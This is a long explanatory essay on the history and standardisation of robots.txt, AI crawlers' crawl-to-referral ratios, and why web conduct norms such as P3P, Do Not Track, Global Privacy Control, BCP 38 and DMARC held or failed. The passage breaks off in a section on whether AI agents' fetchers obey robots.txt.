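Koster submitted the robots.txt rules to the IETF in December 1996 as an Internet-Draft, *A Method for Web Robots Control* (Koster, 1996). The draft gave the rules a formal grammar and added an Allow line, so that a site owner could let robots visit one page in a directory that was otherwise off limits. It expired on 4 June 1997 without becoming an RFC.

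Crawlers kept using robots.txt, though their programmers interpreted it differently. A crawler that misread a Disallow line got no error and fetched the page. The site's owner might find out later from the server's logs or might never find out.

In July 2019 Google proposed making robots.txt a formal standard. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) said that about half a billion websites relied on the file and that ambiguity in the rules made it hard for site owners to write them correctly. The new draft kept the 1994 rules and filled in the cases they had left undefined. According to Rijo's *Explaining robots.txt* (2026), Google also published the source code of the program it used to read the files. A day later it announced that it would stop honouring some unofficial lines that site owners had been adding. A standard helped site owners, and it also helped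 Google, which ran the busiest crawler and had to interpret all those files.

Koster wrote the draft with three Google employees, Gary Illyes, Henner Zeller and Lizzi Sassman. They submitted it as individuals, without a working group. In 2021 the draft, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2021), was still intended as an Informational document and described the rules as ones that crawlers "are expected to obey". In September 2022 it became RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), with the higher status of Proposed Standard. The RFC uses a softer phrase, that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules.

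The rest of the RFC uses MUST often, but in Bradner's sense, which doesn't oblige any operator to adopt the protocol. Koster and colleagues rule out a stronger reading: "These rules are not a form of access authorization." Site owners who need to keep people out should use a real barrier such as a password. Listing a private directory in robots.txt reveals its location, because anyone can open the file.

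### How a crawler reads the file

A crawler is supposed to fetch /robots.txt before any other page on a site. Each host needs its own copy, so a file at example.com does not cover shop.example.com. The file consists of groups, each starting with one or more User-agent lines that name crawlers, followed by Allow and Disallow lines that each give the beginning of a path. Each crawler is identified by a short label called a product token, such as GPTBot for OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data. The same label should appear in the User-Agent header of the crawler's requests.

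Under RFC 9309 the crawler then works as follows:

1. It looks for groups that carry its own name, ignoring the difference between capitals and small letters. If it finds several, it merges them.
2. If it finds none, it uses the group marked with an asterisk, which is for everyone else. If there is no such group, no rules apply.
3. It compares the path it wants with every rule in its group, starting from the first character. The longest rule that matches decides. If an Allow and a Disallow rule tie, the crawler should follow the Allow.
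4. If nothing matches, it may fetch the page.

Suppose a restaurant wants search engines to index its menu but keep out of its booking system, apart from a help page, and wants OpenAI's training crawler to stay away altogether:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /book/
Allow: /book/help

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The table shows how this file applies to three addresses. FinderBot is an invented search crawler with no group of its own, so it uses the asterisk group.

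| Path | FinderBot under RFC 9309 | FinderBot under the 1996 draft | GPTBot under RFC 9309 |
|---|---|---|---|
| /menu | Allowed, since no rule matches | Allowed | Disallowed |
| /book/friday | Disallowed by /book/ | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| /book/help | Allowed, since /book/help (10 characters) beats /book/ (6) | Disallowed, since /book/ comes first | Disallowed |

The two FinderBot columns differ on the help page because Koster's 1996 draft had robots stop at the first rule that matched. A robot that knew only the 1994 text would also stay out of the page, because it would skip the Allow line as unrecognised. For years, the restaurant's owner could not have known how a crawler would interpret the file without knowing which version it followed.

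When reading the last column, people often miss that GPTBot's own group replaces the asterisk group rather than adding to it. If the owner relaxed GPTBot's rule to "Disallow: /photos/", GPTBot could fetch the booking pages.

The RFC also covers what to do when the crawler can't get the robots.txt file. If the server answers with a code from 400 to 499, such as 404 for a missing page, the crawler may fetch anything, so a site that has never had a robots.txt counts as open. If the server fails with a code from 500 to 599, the crawler MUST treat the whole site as closed. If the failure lasts a long time, for example 30 days, the crawler may act as though there were no file or keep using an old copy.

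One of these choices reversed Koster's earlier advice. The 1996 draft recommended that a robot stay away entirely if the server answered a request for robots.txt with 401 or 403, the codes for refused access. The RFC treats any code from 400 to 499 as meaning that the site has no rules, even when the owner has refused to let the crawler read the file. Read literally, this also applies to an overloaded server that answers 429.

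A crawler may keep a copy of the file but should not rely on it for more than 24 hours, unless the server is unreachable. The 1996 draft allowed seven days by default. A compliant crawler therefore sees a new Disallow line within about a day, but the line does not affect pages the crawler has already copied. It also does not guarantee that a page will disappear from search results, because Google can list an address it has never fetched if other sites link to it, as Rijo explains.

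Complaints about rapid-fire requests helped lead to robots.txt, but the standard has no line for limiting a crawler's speed. Some sites add an unofficial "Crawl-delay" line, which Bing has supported since 2009 and Google ignores.

### The exchange of crawling for traffic

Search engines copied a site's pages and, in return, sent it readers. An owner who closed the site to them lost those readers, so most owners closed only the parts where crawling was useless or burdensome. The 1994 text doesn't promise traffic, and no search engine signed anything. Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, nevertheless attribute the file's success to mutual benefit and the voluntary compliance of the major search companies. They add that the legal consequences of ignoring it remain unclear.

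Crawler operators had selfish reasons to read the file too. Koster's 1995 paper describes "black holes", scripts that generate an endless series of links and can trap a robot permanently. Site owners could use robots.txt to steer robots around them, which saved both sides money, much as slow start helped the computer that adopted it. Google's *Robots Refresher* (2025) gives the same two motives, calling the files technically helpful and "good for relations with website owners".

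Those relations mattered because the important crawlers were few and identifiable. A site owner who found Googlebot on a disallowed page knew which company to complain to and which crawler to block. The operator of an anonymous scraper had no such relationship to protect. In *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a paper for a 2024 workshop, Illyes called the arrangement an "honor system" for well-behaved crawlers and added that "for other crawlers, we will always have firewalls".

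This explanation comes largely from Google, which has an interest in presenting its restraint as mutual. But Google's exceptions fit the explanation fairly well. Its AdsBot, which checks the pages that advertisements lead to, ignores the asterisk group and obeys only rules that mention it by name. The RFC has no such exemption. Google can get away with this because the site's owner is usually paying for the advertisements, and because Google publishes the exception and a way to opt out.

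### The Internet Archive's objection

The exchange did less for crawlers that were not search engines. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, shows old copies of web pages through its Wayback Machine. In *Robots.txt meant for search engines don't work well for web archives* (2017), it reported that it had stopped consulting the file on US government and military sites a few months earlier, without problems. It planned to do the same more widely, while still removing pages for owners who asked by email.

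The Archive gave two reasons. Site owners often used robots.txt to hide duplicate pages and large files from search engines, but an archive is meant to hold a complete copy. Also, when a business closed, the new owner of its web address might post a robots.txt that excluded all crawlers. Because the Archive applied the current file to its old copies, the defunct site's whole history disappeared from view. People complained to the Archive about this almost daily.

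Several readers pointed out that the Archive had caused the second problem itself. It could have obeyed the file as it stood on the day of each visit and left older copies alone. Nothing in the 1994 text required a robot to hide pages it had collected earlier. Another reader, who had told robots not to archive some deliberately temporary sites, asked how to keep them out of the Archive now. Another predicted that if the Archive ignored robots.txt, people would find other ways to block it.

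The complaint about search engines is harder to answer, because a Disallow line doesn't include a reason. One reader, who ran a site of tools for IETF participants (tools.ietf.org) on donated hardware, used robots.txt to keep crawlers off pages that took a lot of computing to produce, and would happily have opened all of them to a crawler that slowed down when the server did. A shop might use the same line on similar pages to tidy up its search results, and someone with a personal site might use it for privacy. The Archive could satisfy the first owner by crawling slowly and the second by staying out of search engines, but it could satisfy the third only by not crawling the pages at all.

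### Many pages taken, few visitors returned

AI companies also copy pages, but a model trained on them can answer a question without sending anyone to the source. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, tracks the difference with a *crawl-to-refer ratio*, the number of pages a company crawls for each visitor it sends back. In July 2025 the ratio for Anthropic was 38,000 to 1, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*.

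SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, puts Anthropic at 484 pages fetched for each visitor it sends to a website, down from 47,778 in January. Over the same months, the ratio for Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, rose from 111 to 4,049. OpenAI's ratio more than doubled to 782, but mainly because links from ChatGPT stopped identifying where visitors had come from, so Cloudflare could no longer count many of those visits. Google fetches roughly five pages per visitor, according to PPC Land.

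These figures are unstable and need careful handling. Cloudflare and SEOmator both sell services to worried site owners. Anthropic told Dataconomy (2025) that it could not confirm Cloudflare's figures and that its new search feature was sending sites a fast-growing number of visitors. Forrester (2026), in *Everyone Is Quoting The Same Number And Getting Different Answers*, warns that figures for one metric, from one publisher using one documented method, can differ by a factor of 30 without anyone lying. Such problems cannot fully explain the gap between Google and the AI companies, since even Anthropic's figure for October is nearly a hundred times Google's.

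The purpose of the crawling explains much of the gap. Training accounted for about 80% of AI crawling in the year to August 2025, search for 18% and requests on behalf of a user for 2%, according to PPC Land. A search crawler supplies a service that can link to the site, but a training crawler can't send visitors there. A company can therefore improve its ratio by adding a search feature, even though sites still get nothing in return for its training crawls.

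The older exchange, in which site owners accepted crawling in return for readers, has weakened as well. Google now puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, in its search results, and readers who find their answer there have less reason to click. Cloudflare estimates that getting the same number of visitors from Google became almost ten times harder over a decade. Site owners therefore have reason to reconsider the arrangement even with Google, which gained the most from it.

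### From closed directories to closed sites

Site owners who wanted to refuse AI companies had few obvious crawlers to name in robots.txt until 7 August 2023, when OpenAI published the name GPTBot. Rijo reports that 5% of the world's 1,000 largest websites blocked it at launch and 35.7% did a year later. In September 2023 Google added the token Google-Extended, which applies to a use of the pages rather than to a separate visit. Owners use it to tell Google whether pages its crawlers collect may help train its Gemini models or support their answers (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Google-Extended*). It does not cover AI Overviews, for which Google has since added a separate opt-out. Owners were now using Koster's file, which had told robots where they could go, to control what companies did with the pages they collected.

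The best-known measurement from this period is the "Consent in Crisis" audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data comes from. The group examined 14,000 web domains that feed three widely used training collections. They estimated that in the year to April 2024, robots.txt restrictions spread to about 5% of all the text in those collections and to more than 25% of the text from the most important sources. A new Disallow line could not remove text that was already in the collections. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains robots.txt Rules For AI Crawlers, Emojis, International URLs & More*, likewise distinguishes refusing a crawler entry from telling its operator not to train on pages it already holds.

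In the period the audit describes, publishers were mostly adding these lines themselves. By September 2025, Cloudflare was managing the file for more than 3.8 million domains. AI crawlers were the crawlers that owners most often shut out of entire sites, according to *Googlebot dominates web crawling in 2025 as AI bots surge* (2025).

Cloudflare has also moved from asking crawlers to stay away to blocking them. In July 2026 it announced that from 15 September it would block AI training crawlers from pages with advertisements unless the owner chose otherwise (Constantin, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*, 2026). On 15 September it introduced controls, developed with Apple, Google and Microsoft, for sites that want to stay in search results while refusing training (Cloudflare, *Have it both ways*, 2026). Doing both had been difficult because sites had to choose between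 admitting a company's crawler and losing the readers that company sent them.

Naming every unwanted crawler in robots.txt is still tedious, because the site's owner has to update the list whenever another company launches a crawler. In November 2026, Google's own robots.txt listed 41 AI crawlers that it wants to keep out of Google Maps, including GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot but not Google-Extended (Rijo, 2026, *Google blocks 41 AI crawlers from Maps in its own robots.txt*). Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have promised to support a single line that would refuse training by all of them, and Google plans to start honouring it in 2027 (Moon, 2026, *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*).

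## Why did some standards of conduct hold and others fail?

Crawler operators obeyed robots.txt because doing so was easy, saved them some trouble and kept them on good terms with site owners, who could identify and block them. Other conduct norms lacked at least one of these advantages. Four of those norms have been measured enough to compare: two on web privacy, one on forged network addresses and one on forged email.

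### A condition for compliance

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as a choice, in which people weigh what they gain by breaking a law against the likely punishment. The likely punishment is its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The same reasoning gives a rough test of whether the operator of a program will keep a conduct norm. The operator complies when

*c* < *b* + *p* × *s*

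Here *c* is the cost of complying, *b* is the operator's own benefit from complying, *p* is the chance that someone notices a breach and traces it to the operator, and *s* is the sanction, such as a fine, a block or lost business.

In an example with invented figures, a site's robots.txt disallows pages that would be worth $1,000 a month to a crawler's operator. Staying out saves the operator $200 a month in useless downloads. If the site's owner catches the crawler on those pages, other owners hear of it and block the crawler too, which costs the operator $10,000.

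| | Named crawler | Untraceable client |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying (*c*) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Own benefit (*b*) | $200 | $200 |
| Chance of getting caught (*p*) | 30% | 0.1% |
| Sanction (*s*) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| *b* + *p* × *s* | $3,200 | $210 |
| Complies? | Yes | No |

With these figures, an operator complies whenever *p* is above 8%. If *p* is 0.1%, the sanction would have to exceed $800,000 to make the operator comply, and it is hard to impose any sanction on an operator nobody can find. Schemes that have bots sign their requests are attempts to raise *p*.

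When nobody will catch or punish a breach, the condition becomes *c* < *b*. Interoperability rules easily meet it, because *b* includes getting the message through at all. TCP's slow start also met it, but halving the congestion window after a loss did not.

### P3P

The W3C developed the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) to spare people from reading privacy policies. *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Cranor, 2013) cites an estimate that reading the policy of every site one visits, once a year, would take 244 hours. Lorrie Cranor had chaired the P3P working group, so the paper is partly an account of her own project's failure.

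Under P3P, a site describes its privacy policy in a file, using a fixed vocabulary for the data it collects, the purposes and the recipients. The visitor's browser fetches the file and compares it with the visitor's settings. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a shopper, Claudia, who has set her browser to warn her when a site wants her telephone number. The browser shows no warning while she looks through a catalogue, then warns her at the checkout. According to the specification, P3P has no technical means of making sites follow their policies and leaves that to laws and industry schemes.

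The W3C started formal work on P3P in 1997 and published it as a Recommendation in April 2002. By then six of the ten most popular sites and 30% of the top 100 had adopted it, according to InternetNews' *Finally, Agreement on P3P*. Researchers who tested 5,739 sites a year later found it on about 10%.

Many adopters used P3P to stop Internet Explorer, Microsoft's dominant browser, from blocking their cookies. A cookie is a small piece of data that a site stores in a visitor's browser and gets back with later requests. Advertising companies place cookies through other people's pages, which lets them recognise the same browser on many sites. Version 6 of Internet Explorer rejected these third-party cookies by default unless they came with a "compact policy", a P3P summary made of three- and four-letter codes. It also rejected them if the codes described practices that Microsoft considered unsatisfactory.

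*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) checked the P3P compact policies of 33,139 sites for mistakes that a program could detect, such as nonexistent, missing or contradictory codes. It found mistakes in 11,176 policies, or 34%. Only 21% of the sites had the full policy that the standard requires alongside a compact one. Amazon's compact policy consisted of the made-up code "AMZN", and in 2009 Facebook's had been "HONK".

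Internet Explorer accepted both. It searched for combinations of codes on its list of bad practices and ignored anything it didn't recognise, so meaningless policies passed. About 98% of the faulty policies got cookies past its default settings. Microsoft's support site recommended an invalid policy to get round a problem with cookies, and Leon and colleagues found that exact text 2,756 times. A blog published by O'Reilly offered a valid policy, which 4,360 sites used. The researchers checked 30 of those sites by hand. They could find no readable privacy policy for half of them, and none of the policies they did find matched the codes.

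A few hosting companies repeated one bad policy across hundreds of sites, which somewhat inflated the 34% figure. Counted by domain, the figure is 24%. But an automated check can't detect false statements in a well-formed policy, so the true share of inaccurate policies was probably higher than either number.

Under this arrangement, an honest policy could put a site at a disadvantage. Cranor thought that if Facebook had translated its real practices into P3P, Internet Explorer would probably have blocked its cookies on other sites. Sites faced no penalty for a false or meaningless policy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, but by June 2012 it had brought no public case over P3P. TRUSTe, a company that certified sites' privacy practices, didn't check compact policies, and the sites it certified had errors about as often as other sites.

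Companies gave other reasons for their conduct. Amazon complained of the format's "binary limitations", and TRUSTe's president said that P3P was difficult to implement and that consumers were indifferent to it. The complaint about the format had some merit, because a compact policy could make a site's use of data look broader than it was. That might explain inaccurate policies, but not nonsensical ones such as "HONK".

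The P3P group closed in 2006 because too few companies were taking part. Microsoft removed support for P3P from its browsers in Windows 10, and the W3C retired the specification in August 2018.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track sends a message in the opposite direction, from the browser to the site. The browser adds the line "DNT: 1" to each request to show that the user prefers not to be tracked. The idea came from researchers at Stanford and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The W3C formed a working group to standardise it in September 2011, and by the end of 2012 all the main browsers had added the setting, according to LWN.

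The harder part was agreeing on what a site should do when it received the signal. The group noted in its March 2012 draft that it had no consensus on the definition of tracking (W3C, 2012). Its April 2013 draft offered a provisional definition but noted that there was still no consensus (W3C, 2013). For *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, Tene and Hughes (2014) interviewed participants. One side held that merely collecting the data was wrong, while the other claimed a right to use it and considered this a business necessity. Tene and Hughes also thought the W3C's engineers were poorly prepared to settle a policy dispute among lawyers and lobbyists.

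Microsoft made the dispute worse on 31 May 2012, when it announced that Internet Explorer 10 would turn Do Not Track on by default. Roy Fielding, who was helping to write the specification, responded by changing Apache, the server software that then ran about 60% of websites, so that it ignored the signal from that browser. According to The Register's *Apache man disables Internet Explorer 10 privacy setting* (2012), Fielding attached the message "Apache does not tolerate deliberate abuse of open standards." Yahoo announced that it would also ignore the browser's default signal.

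*Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the final text, sets out the argument against Microsoft's default setting. The signal can't stop tracking by itself. It works only if the companies that receive it believe a person chose to send it, and a default gives them no reason to believe that. The argument has a weakness, because most people never change their default settings, and the same text lets a server interpret the absence of a signal more or less as it likes, within the law. A user who had never opened the settings menu had expressed no wish to be tracked either, but in practice the absence of a signal favoured the advertisers.

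The default also determined how much an advertising company would lose by honouring the signal, since it could no longer track anyone who sent it. That loss may be tolerable if only privacy enthusiasts switch the signal on, but if a major browser sends it for everyone, the company can no longer track a large part of its audience.

In 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance, the trade group that represented much of the industry, left the working group. So did Peter Swire, one of its chairs, who doubted that it would reach agreement (Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*). The group eventually defined tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across "multiple distinct contexts" and keeping, using or sharing data from that activity outside the context where it occurred. A context is a set of sites under the same control. Under this definition,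 a shoe shop can record what its own visitors look at without tracking them, but an advertising company tracks them if it follows them from the shop to a newspaper. Yet Fielding and Singer's text doesn't require a site that receives the signal to stop tracking. It lets the site report which set of rules it follows, and leaves those rules to other documents.

The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the standard. Fielding and Singer reported no sign that browser makers, the companies receiving the signal or anyone else planned to support it as written. Users had shown more interest. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes on privacy, surveyed 503 American adults in November 2018 and found that 23.1% had deliberately switched the signal on (Search Engine Journal's *DuckDuckGo Warns that Google Does Not Respect 'Do Not Track' Browser Setting*). DuckDuckGo's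 chief executive, Weinberg (2019), told the US Senate that only a handful of sites respected the signal.

### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control is technically almost the same as Do Not Track, a short signal that the browser attaches to its requests. But people use it to tell businesses not to sell or share their personal data, which Californians already had the right to demand under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The law defines "sell" and "share", so the signal's designers didn't need advertisers to agree on a definition. California's regulations require businesses to treat the signal as a valid request.

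The California Attorney General announced the first settlement, with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, in August 2022, after checking which companies appeared to be ignoring the signal. Sephora paid $1.2 million. Mondaq lists later settlements with DoorDash, Sling TV, Healthline and Disney, and describes companies' response to such signals as a central issue in these cases. Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million in February 2026. According to WilmerHale, the state alleged that Disney had failed to treat the signal as a valid request. The state also alleged that when people opted out through Disney's web form, the company stopped using their data for its own advertising but kept sharing it with other advertising companies.

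In September 2025 California, Colorado and Connecticut began a joint sweep for businesses that ignored the signal. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that regulators in earlier sweeps sent dozens or hundreds of warning letters, many of which led to enforcement. The firm adds that browser extensions can test whether a site honours the signal. The extensions can't detect every violation, and an outsider would have had trouble finding the sharing alleged against Disney.

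The California legislature also passed a bill on browsers that month (Goodwin's *Multistate Privacy Enforcement Sweep Puts Global Privacy Control in the Spotlight*, 2025), and the governor signed it in October. From January 2027, it requires browsers to give users a setting that sends such a signal. Browser makers had offered a setting for Do Not Track without any law requiring it. The settlements show that ignoring the newer signal can cost a company money, but not how many companies honour it. Three years after the Sephora case, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the state was still finding businesses that refused to honour it (IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*).

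### Forged source addresses

Every packet on the internet carries a sender's address, but the sender fills it in and can enter a false one. An attacker can use a victim's address and send small requests to thousands of servers, which send much larger replies to the victim. These replies can knock the victim offline, and they come from servers whose owners have done nothing wrong.

The best place to stop packets with forged source addresses is the network where the attacker sends them. Its operator knows which addresses its customers hold and can drop any packet with a different source address. Further along, a forged packet looks like any other. In May 2000 the IETF recommended this filtering in BCP 38, a Best Current Practice.

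An operator that follows BCP 38 has to set up filters, keep them up to date and answer complaints when they drop a customer's legitimate traffic, but the people who benefit are potential victims on other networks. Filtering doesn't protect the operator's own customers from floods, because the forged packets in those floods come from other networks.

Compliance is hard to measure because a tester outside a network can't easily send forged packets from inside it. CAIDA, a research group at the University of California, San Diego, asks volunteers to run a program called Spoofer that tries to send packets with false addresses. Internet Society (2013) published an estimate, based on those tests, that about 25% of networks let forged packets out. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues analysed the tests for the year to August 2019 and found that at least a quarter of the tested networks still did. The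 volunteers aren't a random sample, and the set of networks changes from year to year, so there may have been modest progress over those six years, but not a large improvement unless the sample shifted a great deal.

*Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft, surveys more recent work that uses other methods. In *Aliens Among Us*, Anghel (2026) searched 11 million records of packets' routes from 2017 to 2024 for source addresses that should never appear on the public internet, and found them linked to 20% of all visible networks. Although this is lower than a quarter, it doesn't show improvement, because it counts a different fault over a longer period. According to the same work, nearly half of the attacks that flood a network with raw traffic involve forged packets.

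CAIDA also names networks that let out forged packets, in monthly emails to operators' mailing lists. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025), which covers the United States and Canada, inferred no repairs that month. It listed one network, ACS-INTERNET, that had been letting out forged packets since September 2016. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists six networks as repaired, including ACS-INTERNET after more than nine years. The lists don't show whether embarrassment contributed to the repairs.

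Perhaps three-quarters of networks follow the standard for filtering out traffic with forged addresses. That would count as a success in many fields, but an attacker needs only a few unfiltered networks to send from, and the networks that do filter can do little about it. By contrast, Floyd thought the internet could survive a few computers that cheated on congestion control.

### Email authentication

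Email has a similar flaw. The protocol that carries it lets a sender write any address in the "From" line, so a fraudster can send a message that appears to come from a bank. Engineers have added three checks, all of which depend on records that a domain's owner publishes in the DNS, the internet's directory of names:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lists the servers that may send mail for the domain.
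- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) has the sending server sign each message, and the receiver checks the signature against a published key.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires at least one of those checks to pass for the same domain that the reader sees in the "From" line. It also tells receivers what to do when neither does.

The owner chooses one of three DMARC policies. With "none", the owner asks receivers to treat the message as they otherwise would, with "quarantine" to treat it as suspicious, and with "reject" to refuse it. As APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) explains, receivers can also send the owner reports, which help to find both forgeries and mistakes in the owner's set-up. Such mistakes are common enough to be a problem. If a shop sends its newsletter through a contractor and forgets to authorise the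 contractor's servers, a "reject" policy can lead receivers to refuse the newsletter.

Adoption was slow until October 2023, when Google and Yahoo announced that from February 2024 anyone sending more than about 5,000 messages a day to their users would need SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record. Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* counted 2.32 million more organisations with DMARC by mid-December 2024, more than twice the pace of the year before. AutoSPF cites a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail inboxes that year. Both companies sell email authentication services, but figures from Berezin (2026), who tracks how mail servers are set up, also show the surge. Microsoft imposed similar rules in May 2025, and Gmail began refusing non-compliant mail outright that November, according to DMARCguard's *Google, Yahoo, and Microsoft DMARC Requirements* (2026).

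The rules accept a policy of "none", which is meant to be a temporary setting while an owner looks for mistakes. That takes most organisations six to eight weeks, but many owners went no further. In Berezin's 2026 count, 458,467 domains had a DMARC record, but the owners of only 46.9% of them asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail, a slightly smaller share than a month earlier. DMARCguard scanned 5.49 million domains and found a record on 30.4% and a policy of "reject" on 6.0%.

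Berezin also describes a drawback for people who run their own mail servers. Large providers now set the rules for everyone, and a new independent server has trouble getting its mail accepted at all.

### The four cases in the formula

Nobody has measured the four quantities for any of these standards, so the table gives rough judgements. Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control have separate rows because the law changed the sanction.

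| Standard | Cost (*c*) | Own benefit (*b*) | Chance of getting caught (*p*) | Sanction (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3P, stated honestly | Blocked cookies | Very small | High for nonsense codes, low for a plausible lie | Almost none |
| Do Not Track | Lost advertising income, rising with the number of users who send the signal | Very small | Low, since tracking happens on the company's servers | None |
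| Global Privacy Control in California | Much the same | Very small | Moderate | Settlements of up to a few million dollars |
| BCP 38 | Work, and some lost legitimate traffic | Small | Low without a volunteer inside the network | A place on a public list |
| Email authentication, for bulk senders | Some work | Fewer forgeries, better delivery | Close to certain | Google or Yahoo refuses the mail |

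P3P and email authentication each had a powerful company behind them, and in practice each standard meant what that company's software tested for. Internet Explorer tested for the absence of certain codes, so sites left them out. Gmail tests for signatures and a DMARC record, so senders supply them. Google got more of what it wanted than Microsoft did because a receiver can check a signature mathematically when the message arrives, while no browser can check a company's statement about what it will do with a cookie next month. Leon and colleagues expected that sites would have fixed malformed policies if Internet Explorer had rejected them, but warned that less detectable errors might have increased.

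For bulk senders, authentication has become close to an interoperability rule, since an unsigned message may not arrive. The IETF has the most experience with rules of that kind. RFC 5218 (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) examines why some protocols spread and others don't. It counts a protocol as successful if it is widely deployed and meets its original goals. The most important conditions it identifies are that the protocol fills a real need and that early adopters benefit before everyone else joins. Thaler and Aboba also think success is most likely when the people who do the work are the ones who benefit. They found that technical quality mattered less at the start than one might expect.

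In the formula's terms, Thaler and Aboba describe protocols for which *b* exceeds *c*, so nobody has to catch or punish a breach. Their examples include TCP, HTTP and the protocol that carries email. BCP 38 and Do Not Track fail their test about who gains. P3P was widely deployed but useless, which makes it an awkward case for anyone who judges a standard by its adoption. In 2010, 48 of the 100 most visited sites were sending compact policies, and at least 21 of those had errors.

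The formula assumes that an operator knows what compliance would involve. While the Do Not Track group was arguing over what tracking meant, a company that wanted to cooperate couldn't have worked out its own *c*. The formula also assumes that operators do the calculation, and BCP 38 is the most instructive case here. The benefit of filtering outgoing packets is small and there is hardly any sanction for not doing it, so the formula predicts that few networks will filter, yet most of the tested ones do. This is probably due partly to equipment that filters by default and partly to habit and professional ethics, since many network engineers regard letting forged packets out as bad workmanship, whether or not anyone is checking.

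Self-interest also fails to explain why many networks don't filter incoming packets that falsely claim to come from inside, even though this filtering protects the network that does it. If self-interest were the only factor, the practice should be more common than filtering outgoing packets, but Luckie and colleagues found that at least two-thirds of the networks they tested didn't do it. The most likely explanation is that nobody at those networks had weighed the pros and cons. An engineer has to know that the filter exists and remember to switch it on.

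## Do today's AI agents follow the existing rules?

AI assistants open web pages while a person waits for an answer, and the companies that run them disagree about whether robots.txt covers those visits. Site owners expect a crawler to read the file but don't expect a browser to, because a person has decided to open the page, and an assistant doesn't fit either description well.

### Crawler or user agent?

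According to OpenAI's documentation, site owners can use robots.txt to block GPTBot, which crawls pages for training, and OAI-SearchBot, which finds pages for ChatGPT's search results. OpenAI says of ChatGPT-User, which opens pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, that "because these actions are initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply." The documentation used to apply robots.txt to all three programs, but OpenAI later removed that wording, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

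Perplexity says its fetcher generally ignores robots.txt for the same reason, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports. Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, also opens pages in response to people's questions, but Anthropic tells site owners that it honours robots.txt, as the company's crawlers do. Anthropic deals separately with the browsers it hosts for Claude to use when completing tasks for people. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI states no position in the documentation for its Grok models.

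The standards don't settle the matter. RFC 9110 uses "user agent" for any program that starts a request, including a crawler. RFC 9309 sets rules for crawlers but doesn't mention fetches that a person triggers. The W3C uses "user agent" more narrowly, for software such as a browser, and its guidance is that this software should put its user's interests first, with duties such as protection, honesty and loyalty. Refusing to open a page the user had asked for would fit badly with the duty of loyalty, and that helps OpenAI's case. But these are duties to the user, and they don't determine what the program owes the site.

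OpenAI's argument works best when someone pastes in a link and asks for a summary. That person could have opened the page in a browser, and no one would have expected the browser to read robots.txt first. The argument is weaker for the diner who asks for good restaurants in Shenzhen, because the model, not the diner, chooses the pages, and it may choose many. Chen and colleagues cite a measurement by Sayyid-Ali and colleagues in which one question could trigger 10 to 40 fetches. Koster had a similar objection to personal robots in 1995.

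Chen and colleagues think an AI assistant combines three older roles. It fetches a page for one person, as a browser does. It rewrites the page for the model, much as some mobile services compress pages for slow connections. It may also answer other people's questions from the stored copy, as a shared cache does. Each role has its own rules or none, so the vendor can choose which to follow.

Cloudflare classifies programs by who directs their traffic. In *The age of agents*, its URL Scanner qualifies as a "verified bot" because the scanner's owner directs the requests it sends. The hosted browser that the scanner runs on doesn't qualify, and Cloudflare puts tools of that kind in a separate category, "signed agents". Sites can mistake such tools for people if they check only the traditional User-Agent header. When the programmer Simon Willison examined requests from ChatGPT's agent mode, which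 operates a browser on OpenAI's computers, that header looked like ordinary Chrome's, and he at first thought ChatGPT was being dishonest. Another header, with a cryptographic signature, gave the agent's address as chatgpt.com.

### Scrapers in early 2025

ChatGPT-User once behaved like a crawler that obeys robots.txt. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt file on a busy university website every two weeks and watched what bots did. The first version allowed almost everything. The second set a 30-second delay between requests, the third disallowed all but one directory, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. The last two exempted eight bots, most of them from search engines.

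On average, bots complied with the pause 62% of the time, with the directory rule 31% of the time and with the total ban 26% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. But part of the difference comes from how they measured compliance with the pause. They counted the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds, and many bots had been leaving gaps that long before the rule was introduced.

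The averages also hide large differences between bots:

| Bot | Company | Promised to obey? | Directory rule | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
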